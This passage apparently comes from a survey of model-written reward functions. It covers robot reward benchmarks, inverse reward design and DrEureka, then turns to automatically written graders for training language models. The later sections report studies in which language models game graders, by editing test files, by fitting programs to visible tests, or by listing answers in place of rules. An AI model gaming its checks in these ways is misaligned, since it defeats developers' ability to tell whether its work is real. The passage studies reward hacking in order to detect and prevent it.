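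A lack of variation may partly explain the result. The Meta-World rewards were all at similar distances, and most of the tasks were easy enough that nearly every reward worked. But the result also fits Singh and colleagues' 2009 finding that the best reward for a learner can differ from the measure of its success.

These distances measure how far a generated reward is from the reference reward, which is not the same as the intended goal. The reference reward is one programmer's attempt at a useful training signal, with its own shaping terms and weights, and a generated reward could be farther from it because it avoids one of the reference's faults. The distances also depend on which transitions are sampled. BIRD's researchers took theirs from competent policies, which is sensible for comparing how rewards treat success, but the same kind of sample made Mirage look harmless. A generated reward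 that gives far too much reward for a shortcut could still have a distance of 0.2 or less if competent policies never took the shortcut.

### What people saw in the videos

To test whether high scores went with the intended behaviour, two BIRD authors watched 257 clips of trained policies on 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated each clip from 1 to 5 for completion (whether the robot did the task) and, on most tasks, for naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same clips, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

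| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

On Meta-World, people and the benchmark mostly agreed. It is easy to see whether a drawer is open.

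The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' scores were more generous than the benchmark's. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but at that camera distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark score used contact-force data that the raters didn't have, so it is probably the better guide to completion there. On HumanoidBench, the raters' scores were much harsher than the benchmark's. The robots earned reward for moving forward and staying upright, but the raters didn't regard this as walking or crawling. The raters also gave nearly every clip a very low rating, and with so little variation the correlation would have been weak in any case.

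The two raters agreed less on naturalness than on completion. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, although they both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings.

### The limits of judging by eye

A vision-language model probably can't see anything in a video that a person can't. In BIRD, the model gets 20 frames from each run. A run on Assistax or HumanoidBench lasts 1,000 steps, so the frames are about 50 steps apart and can miss brief events. The model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The human raters noticed this, and the researchers rendered the clips again.

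The judge, Claude Opus 5, was least accurate on the best policies. Its completion ratings were off by about 0.42 on average for clips with high benchmark scores, nearly double its error on weaker ones. The human raters were off by about 0.23 at every level. Some high scores on HumanoidBench went to robots that weren't really walking, but that probably doesn't explain the judge's larger error, since the two human raters watched the same clips and stayed closer to the scores. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good, because the judge can no longer distinguish the better ones.

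The researchers recommend giving the judge the relevant numbers, such as speed when the task is about speed. The Gran Turismo judge agreed with people more often when it had data from the game as well as video. But the numbers have to be the right ones, because a judge that receives only the average contact force will miss a single violent blow.

Checking only the ratings that a rater is unsure of would have missed many errors in BIRD's data. Human ratings given with high confidence were the most accurate, but low-confidence ratings were slightly more accurate than medium-confidence ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

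### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Of the 67 humanoid policies in the study, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In videos of high-scoring policies, the robots flail as they move.

Reinforcement learning is known for producing odd movements, so this might have been a quirk of training. To rule that out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. HumanoidBench's reward multiplies terms for posture, low effort and speed towards a target of 1 metre per second, none of which describes a gait.

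In *Assistax* (2025), a robot arm is meant to scratch a patient's itch by pressing with a force of 3 newtons while moving at 0.1 metres per second. One policy that scored well on the reference reward pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. BIRD's researchers cite a safety standard for robots that work near people and note that such a force would cause severe pain. Simulators can exaggerate brief contact forces, so the exact figure may not mean much, but a force a thousand times too high is hard to attribute to the physics engine alone.

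A single dangerous step has little effect on a score averaged over a long run. BIRD's score for Assistax is the share of steps on which the tool is on target with an acceptable force, so one step of dangerous force in a run of 1,000 lowers the score by at most 0.001.

### How much the human study shows

The study had only two raters, both authors who knew its purpose, and they may have been quicker than other people to call a movement unnatural. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that most people would agree about the cases they rely on. This is convincing for the humanoids, where the raters gave the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings and marked all 73 as high-confidence. It is much less convincing for the robot arms, where they were confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. Showing the same clips to a dozen strangers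 would settle most of the doubt at little cost.

The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the nine humanoids also don't show how often a search ends in such a policy.

A deeper objection is that natural movement may not be part of the goal. A factory arm doesn't need to move gracefully, and under BIRD's definition, a strange method would count as unnatural even if it worked better than the expected one. This is a fair objection to using naturalness as a general standard, and I would not read much into the low ratings for robot arms.

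That doesn't apply to the humanoids or the scratching arm, though. The humanoids' average completion rating was 0.10, so in the raters' view most of them weren't walking or crawling at all. And a patient's request to have an itch scratched implies how much force the robot should use.

### Finding the faulty part

When a trained robot does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in the generated reward, the benchmark's own measure, or the training. BIRD records each policy's score under both its own generated reward and the reference reward. Together with a person's judgment, these scores narrow down the cause.

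| Total under the generated reward | Benchmark score | Person's verdict | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Failure | The generated reward |
| High | High | Failure | The benchmark's measure, and usually the generated reward too |
| High | Low | Success | The benchmark's measure, or something the video doesn't show |
| Low | Low | Failure | The training, or a reward that is too hard to learn from |

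A good demonstration provides a reference for judging whether a policy's reward is high. If the generated reward is higher for the demonstration than for the trained policy, the training fell short, but if it is lower, the reward is wrong. The dense cube reward fails this check because hovering scores higher than a proper lift, so more training would only produce better hovering.

*HumanoidBench* (2024) describes an apparent failure of training. In its hurdle task, the robot learned to run at the right speed but crashed into the hurdle instead of jumping, using a pose that kept it from falling over. The researchers explain that jumping would have earned more reward, but that the robot didn't explore enough to discover this.

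The hopping and rocking humanoids show that the benchmark's reward is at fault, because no generated reward was used to train them. The generated rewards are also at fault, since the nine flailing policies were trained on them and a better reward would have taught those policies to walk. But a supervised search like Eureka ranks candidates on this benchmark by the reference reward, so it had no basis for selecting the better one.

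The Assistax benchmark has an optional second reward for the patient's preferences, which users can add to the task reward. In the scratching task, the policy that pressed too hard did badly on this second reward. That result was a warning of the problem, but the preference reward was not part of the score.

Each failure found this way can be added to the set of comparisons for the alignment coefficient. Once the set pairs a clip of backward hopping with a clip of proper walking, any later reward that scores the hopping higher will fail that comparison before anyone trains a robot on it.

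## Using a reward outside the setting it was designed for

The tests in the previous section compare behaviour in the environment the reward was written for. Robots often have to work in other environments, where a reward that caused no trouble before can fail. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target while keeping off the grass, and her test maps contain only dirt and grass. Her reward subtracts 1 for each square of dirt the robot crosses and 3 for each square of grass. It has no term for lava, so crossing lava subtracts nothing. On a map with lava, the robot will therefore prefer lava to both dirt and grass.

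More testing on the old maps would not reveal the problem, because on those maps a reward with a penalty of 1,000 for a square of lava leads to the same behaviour as one with no penalty.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. The robot works out which goals would have led a competent designer to write that reward for the training environments, and plans cautiously wherever the evidence leaves the goal uncertain.

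In their model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The designer is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour is truly good in training:

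$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

$P(w^*)$ is the robot's belief beforehand, and $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

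Suppose the training map offers a shortcut over 4 squares of grass and a detour over 8 squares of dirt. Under the engineer's reward, the total penalty is 12 for the shortcut and 8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that she could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. If the true penalty for a square of grass is 3, the chance that she picks the reward leading to the detour is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6}) = 0.88$. If the true penalty is 1, the shortcut would have been better, and the chance is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-2}) = 0.12$. A robot that initially considered the two penalties equally likely is now 88% sure that the true penalty is 3.

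The robot has learned nothing about lava because neither route crosses any. The true weight of lava drops out of every term, so the robot's belief about that weight does not change. Suppose the robot considers values of +10, 0 and −10 per square equally likely, and a new map has 4 squares of lava in place of the grass.

| True value of a lava square | Shortcut over lava | Detour over dirt |
|---|---|---|
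| +10 | 40 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | −8 |
| −10 | −40 | −8 |
| Average | 0 | −8 |
| Worst case | −40 | −8 |

A robot drives over the lava if it takes the written reward literally or maximises the average of the rewards the designer might have intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose by the worst case among those rewards, which favours the detour. They acknowledge that this rule would also keep the robot away from squares of gold, and they expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar terrain will work better than always avoiding it.

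"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every training square, but one read the new squares as the target and the other read them as grass. The literal robot could go to these squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised.

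The hardest versions had no feature for lava, only 50 raw numbers per square. Caution still worked well when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

No human designers took part in these tests, so they don't check the method's assumptions about designers. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in training and that any errors are random, not systematic. The robot must also be given the environments the designer had in mind, and the true reward must be among the candidates it evaluates. The method uses the written reward only through the behaviour it produces in training. One odd consequence is that if the engineer had foreseen lava and set a penalty of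 1,000 for it, but had no training map containing lava, the size of the penalty would not affect the formula's result.

### Two aids for human designers

Part of the difficulty is that one reward has to suit many environments at once. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment. Their method treats every one as evidence about the same true reward:

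$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i).$$

A designer can decide how much a vase matters relative to a table in one room, and how much a person matters relative to a table in another, without weighing all three together. The robot plans with the average reward function under the resulting belief.

In two studies, people recruited online adjusted reward weights with sliders until a planner reproduced a path shown on the screen. Thirty people did this for five grid maps, and another 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to allow for a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. On new environments, the shortfall from the best possible path was 69.8% smaller with the combined rewards than with the single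 reward. The combined rewards still did better when Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the single reward, so the inference step alone doesn't explain the gain.

Follow-up studies found narrower benefits. Separate rewards helped most when each map had three or four of the five terrain types. With two types the problem was easy either way, and with all five the designer had to balance every type on every map. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were also shown the correct path, whereas a real designer has to decide what it is.

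Someone also has to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program propose the next one. It keeps a set of plausible true rewards and picks the environment $M$ whose answer from the designer should reduce the uncertainty $H$ the most:

$$\text{gain}(M) = H(w^*) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w^* \mid \text{the designer's reward for } M)\big].$$

A designer's choice on a map helps distinguish two plausible rewards only if the rewards lead to different routes there. Such maps are worth showing to the designer, and the current reward often fails on them.

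In the test task, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better rewards than random environments or the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then wrote rewards for the same task, and the proposed environments again did best, with the fewest violations of seven rules against things like collisions and leaving the road. Some difficult cases had little traffic, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. In other cases the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts rated as bad driving even though it broke none of the seven rules.

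The program can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. If nobody has programmed lava into the simulator, the search will never find it, whereas inverse reward design at least makes the robot cautious when lava appears. The search also takes a lot of computation, because it has to find the best behaviour for every plausible reward in every candidate environment. With 100 rewards and 100 environments, it has to solve 10,000 planning problems. In reinforcement learning, each could require a training run, and He and Dragan leave open how to avoid this.

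### Could these methods help with model-written rewards?

None of the reward-writing systems described so far uses inverse reward design or either of these aids, and there appears to be no published application of them to rewards written by a language model. Inverse reward design suits Eureka in one respect, because Eureka keeps a reward when the policy trained on it scores well in a particular simulator, which is close to what the method assumes about a human designer. Eureka's search also produces dozens of trained policies, which could help to estimate $Z$. But the inference would at best recover the fitness function that guided the search, so it would miss whatever that function leaves out.

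Combining separate rewards looks riskier, because a language model may repeat the same mistake in every environment. In the grass example, one reward moved the odds from even to about 7 to 1. Treating five rewards with the same misunderstanding as independent evidence would move them to about 22,000 to 1. Searching for revealing environments seems more promising, since a person can watch what the robot does in each one, whether a person or a language model wrote the reward.

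### DrEureka

Moving from a simulator to a real robot is a common case of using a reward outside its original setting. A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving in ways a real machine could not sustain. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Eureka to deal with this. The main test was making the Go1, a small four-legged robot, run at 2 metres per second.

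1. GPT-4 writes and revises rewards as in Eureka, but the task description now includes a safety instruction. For the Go1, this asks for a level torso about 0.34 metres high, smooth leg movements and joints that stay clear of their limits.
2. A program runs the best policy in simulators with altered physics, changing one quantity at a time. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. Motor strength, for example, could vary from 0.5 to 2 times normal.
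3. GPT-4 reads these limits and chooses what to vary during training, and by how much. In one answer it narrowed motor strength to between 0.75 and 1.75, and allowed small changes in gravity to stand in for slopes. It writes 16 such sets of ranges.
4. A new policy trains on each set, in simulators whose physics varies at random within the ranges. It then runs on the real robot without further training.

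Training on varied physics, called domain randomisation, is meant to make the real world look like one more of the variations seen in training. Step 2 keeps GPT-4 from choosing values that make the task hopeless, but the program tests each quantity separately, so a combination of two extreme values could still be too hard.

The final Go1 reward is the product of five factors, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A torso 10 centimetres too low lowers the height factor to $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, which reduces the total reward by 39% regardless of the other factors.

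Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Physics during training | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | Fixed | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, without step 2 | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
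| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The average DrEureka policy ran 26% faster than the human design. The best ran 39% faster, but DrEureka has no way to identify it without trying all 16 on the robot. The human design was at some disadvantage, because its policy had trained for a range of speeds and the test used only one.

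Most of the gain came from the physics ranges, not the reward. With the same human-chosen ranges, the real robot reached 1.35 metres per second using the DrEureka reward and 1.32 using the human-written one. This suggests the model-written reward was about as good as the human one on the real robot, still a useful result for a reward that nobody tuned by hand.

The safety instruction determined whether the robot ran or fell over. Without it, and with fixed physics, the policy reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation, faster than the 1.70 of the policy trained with the instruction, but on the real robot it fell on its face at the starting line. It had learned to run with three feet and a hip dragging along the ground. The reward penalized jerky actions and rotation but had no term for the height of the torso. As in the lava example, the reward did not penalize something that had done no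 harm in training.

People wrote the safety instructions for each DrEureka task, including details such as the torso height and, for another task, a suggested scale of 0.00001 for any penalty on motor torque. The paper's description of DrEureka as working "without human supervision" is therefore overstated.

On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube. The human design turned it 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and the average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67. But the average DrEureka policy dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds, while the human design held it for the full 20. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians without dropping it. That is 190% more than the human design, although the introduction to *DrEureka* gives the increase as nearly 300%.

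The last task, walking on a yoga ball, had no human design to compare with, and the simulator modeled the soft ball as rigid. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds while a person held a tether to keep it within a safe area. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it walked on the ball for more than four minutes.

### When training results don't predict performance in use

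*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used model-written rewards for a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors. The hand had to hold an object off its palm and rotate it about three axes, with the palm facing up or down. The researchers first trained policies that were given the object's exact position, then trained others to imitate them using only touch and joint readings. The touch-based policies ran on the real hand with ten household objects, for up to 30 seconds at a time.

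| Who wrote the reward | Simulation, full information: turns | Seconds held | Real hand, touch only: turns | Seconds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

The human-written reward led to the steadiest grip in simulation but the least steady on the real hand. The ranking of the three models by number of turns also changed between the two settings. Field and colleagues suggest that the model-written rewards led to faster, more reactive movements, which hurt performance with the simulator's abrupt contact signals but helped with the smoother signals of real sensors. For one axis with the palm up, however, the human-written reward did slightly better than all three model-written ones.

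With Eureka's original prompt, none of five language models produced a reward that solved the task. The researchers then changed the prompt to list all the variables (more than 70) and to let the model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object. Solve rates rose to between 10% and 84%, depending on the model.

The ranking of rewards can also change within the same simulator. In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) compared an expert's reward with rewards written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for routing data through a simulated network of 140 satellites. During one second of training, the policies trained on GPT-5.4's reward delivered the most data at most checkpoints. The researchers then stopped the learning and ran the policies for 12 seconds while the satellites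 moved. In this test, policies trained on the expert's reward delivered 1,452 megabits per second, compared with 1,410 for Claude Opus 4.6's reward and 1,324 for GPT-5.4's. Results varied widely across the ten runs for each reward, so the order is uncertain, but GPT-5.4's reward no longer led.

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a simulated four-legged robot at speeds up to 1.9 metres per second and tested it at up to 2.1. When the prompt prescribed a gait for each range of speeds, reward code from GPT-5.5 failed in every run at 1.9 and above, while a reward based on formal constraints from another model, Qwen 3.6, succeeded in every run. Without prescribed gaits, GPT-5.5's code worked at every speed and Qwen's constraints failed from 1.6 upwards, so neither way of writing the reward was reliably better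 at the edge of the training range.

Another approach gives the robot an example of the movement as well as a reward. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* by Li, He and colleagues (2026), GPT-6 Astra designs a reference motion, trains a policy to follow it, and revises the motion or the reward after watching the result. In a study with 57 people covering 19 tasks on four robots, this method averaged a rating of 3.97, compared with 2.10 for a Eureka-style search that revised only the reward. A version that never revised the motion got 3.60, so most of the difference came from having a reference motion at all. The researchers also built one of the robots, a small gorilla designed by the model, after correcting the remaining design faults by hand, and the learned behaviours ran on it directly.

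Generated rewards can also be used to score recorded runs of a real robot before training. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a test that used recordings of people steering a robot through successful and failed attempts at tasks such as picking up a cube. Rewards that a language model wrote without help barely distinguished success from failure, averaging 53.9% where guessing gives 50%. Rewards written with guidance from a causal model averaged 96.5%. The test puts no robot at risk, but it does not show what a policy would learn from either kind of reward.

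## Automatically written graders for training language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves. In the simplest case, the state is a question, the action is a complete answer, and a program called a grader or verifier computes the reward. For a maths question, the grader compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs unit tests, which call the submitted program with known inputs and check its outputs. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training uses tens of thousands of tasks, too many for people to write a grader for each, so language models now write many of the graders.

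A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prints a minimal unit-test reward in about 20 lines of Python. It returns 1 if the program passes every test within three seconds and 0 otherwise. A common training method then samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training encourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

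where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

If two of eight answers pass, those two get 1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. A wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same 1.73 as a correct one.

### How models write and check graders

A good test suite has to accept correct programs and reject plausible wrong ones. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) calls these properties soundness and discrimination. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) generates test inputs, their correct outputs and, where needed, a function that checks whether two different outputs are equivalent. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) filters model-written tests. It discards invalid inputs, recomputes every output by running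 a reference program, and keeps only tests that expose at least one faulty program. It then groups tests that catch the same faulty programs, to keep the suite small and varied.

When there is no reference program, test writing can be trained alongside programming. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the idea of scoring each program by how many generated tests it passes. This works as long as wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs, and it can fail when many tests are wrong or the task has only two possible outputs.

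Models can also write the task and its grader together. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model collected data on a topic such as travel, wrote tools for searching it, and wrote a task, a solution and a Python function to check solutions. If the solution failed the check, the model revised the solution or the function until the solution passed. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

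For questions without a checkable answer, such as medical advice, a model can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) generates one for each question, and another model applies it during training. With $g_k = 1$ if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds, and negative weights for things the answer should avoid, the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is

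$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for stating the correct dose, 2 for explaining when to see a doctor and −1 for recommending an unnecessary drug. An answer that states the correct dose, doesn't say when to see a doctor and doesn't recommend the drug gets 3 points. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its score is (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

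### A trip planner and its grader

One of DeepSeek's tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. Everything has to be in that day's city. On the second day, a more expensive hotel means tighter limits on other spending. A simple grader for this task might look like this (the code is an illustration, not DeepSeek's):

```python
def verify(plan, db):
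    chosen = [v for day in plan for k, v in day.items() if k != "time"]
    if len(chosen) != len(set(chosen)):
        return 0                       # something repeats
    for day in plan:
        if any(db.city_of(day[k]) != day["city"] for k in PLACES):
            return 0                   # wrong city
    price, meals, ratings, ticket = db.lookup(plan[1])
    if price >= 800:
        return int(meals < 350 and min(ratings) >= 4.0 and ticket < 120)
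    if price >= 500:
        return int(max(ratings) >= 4.0 and ticket < 180)
    return int(max(ratings) >= 3.2)
```

For example, a plan might include a 900-yuan hotel on the second day, meals costing 340 yuan, restaurants rated 4.2 and 4.5, and a 100-yuan ticket. It gets a reward of 1 if it also meets the other conditions. If the meals cost 360 yuan instead, the reward drops to 0. Checking a plan takes a fraction of a second, though finding a valid one may take a long time.

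This grader has two mistakes. It never counts the days, so a two-day plan can pass. It also rejects a plan in which a restaurant shares the hotel's name, because it treats the name as a repeat. Running a correct three-day solution would not reveal the missing count, and would reveal the naming problem only if that solution included such a restaurant. Discarding tasks that the model never solves would not catch the missing count either, since a two-day plan would count as a solution. Someone would have to test the grader on deliberately wrong plans, much as the three-stage filter tests its suites on faulty programs.

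### How graders differ from robot rewards

| | Eureka's robot rewards | Unit tests and answer checkers | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Simulator state at every step | Finished program or final answer | Text of the answer, read by a model |
| Number of tasks | One per search | Often thousands | Often thousands |
| Revision | After every round of training | Mostly before training, with repairs during it | Mostly before training |
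| Better measure | Fitness function | Reference solution, larger test suite or online judge | Stronger models or human experts |

A grader that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that this can encourage guessing and made-up reasoning. A robot's reward is usually based on more information about how the robot got its result.

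Eureka can try 16 rewards for a task and keep the one that trains the best robot. Comparing alternatives this way for thousands of graders in one training run would take far too much compute. Developers instead have to find most faults by testing the graders directly or reading what the model does during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run, even though its developers had audited the environments before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a deliberate search for exploits found many that had not appeared in training.

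A better measure often exists but is too slow to use as the reward. *HARDTESTGEN*, for example, can check its tests by submitting programs to the website that published the problem, but waiting for those verdicts throughout training would take too long.

### How often graders are wrong

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models try to write repairs for 49 real software repair tasks that would pass the tests but behave differently from the reference repair. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Not every difference is a mistake, and counting only differences on cases that the bug report describes lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%.

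Model-written tests can also reject correct repairs. When Rajan asked a model for tests to block these bad repairs, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the reference repair. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of tasks in unfiltered, model-written web environments could be carried out.

The rate of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. If a grader accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones at random, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

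$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so $J$ is 0.7. Training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. Tolerance of grading errors varies between models. In one of the reviewed experiments, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with accurate rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

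Training can reinforce whatever triggers a systematic error in the grader. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers planted such errors in an arithmetic grader. Gupta and Joshi report that training with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular word reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The grader's overall error rate before training wouldn't distinguish these cases.

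### Countdown-Code

To measure reward hacking, researchers need a true reward that they can calculate exactly but keep out of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides one through a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into a target using arithmetic. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes after any edits, while the true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle.

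The researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning on the proxy. Two learned to tamper with the files, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. The six models that had not previously cheated learned to imitate the full set, then went through the same reinforcement learning. At first they almost never cheated, but within 100 steps two were exploiting the test, and both cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

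The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the full set. In a second experiment, it cheated about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples, of which only 100 (5%) were bad. The clean examples in the larger set may have counteracted the bad ones.

The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the models could see some tests but not others. A model judge classed 41% of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests as cheating, compared with 4% before any of this training. The models cheated by fitting their programs to the visible tests rather than by editing a file. The judge's agreement with people was only moderate to substantial, so these figures are less exact than those for the puzzle.

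A developer could block the original exploit by making the test file read-only, as Khalifa and colleagues recommend. That wouldn't remove the bad examples from the imitation data. Keeping only solutions that pass a test also keeps any that passed by changing the test.

### Passing without learning the rule

A model can also exploit a grader without changing any files. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which trains travel east or west and the model has to find a short rule that explains which go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual grader applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the directions, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains, which doesn't explain why they go east.

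The researchers added a check that renames every train and car but doesn't change their colours or other features. The red-car rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 produced four answers that passed the usual check but failed the renamed one, while the smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368. For GPT-5 mini, the number of such answers rose from zero at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule 3% of the time, but the usual grader would have scored it at about 77%.

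Helff and colleagues attribute these shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because none of the models trained without it produced any. But two of the three OLMo models trained that way didn't either, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained the GPT models. Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual check and the other by the renamed check. In the copy trained with the usual check, the two scores separated around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the other copy.

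Checking the rule with changed names catches only answers that depend on names. An answer could still pass by listing descriptions that single out each eastbound train, such as "has a short red car and a long blue one, or has three green cars". Testing the rule on new trains would catch many such answers.

### What a model learns before it exploits its grader

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs that appear before cheating becomes common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 3,200 programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and measured real success with a complete set. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the training tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

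During training, the model was repeatedly shown fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what might make the tests accept a wrong one. Two other models scored its replies.

| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
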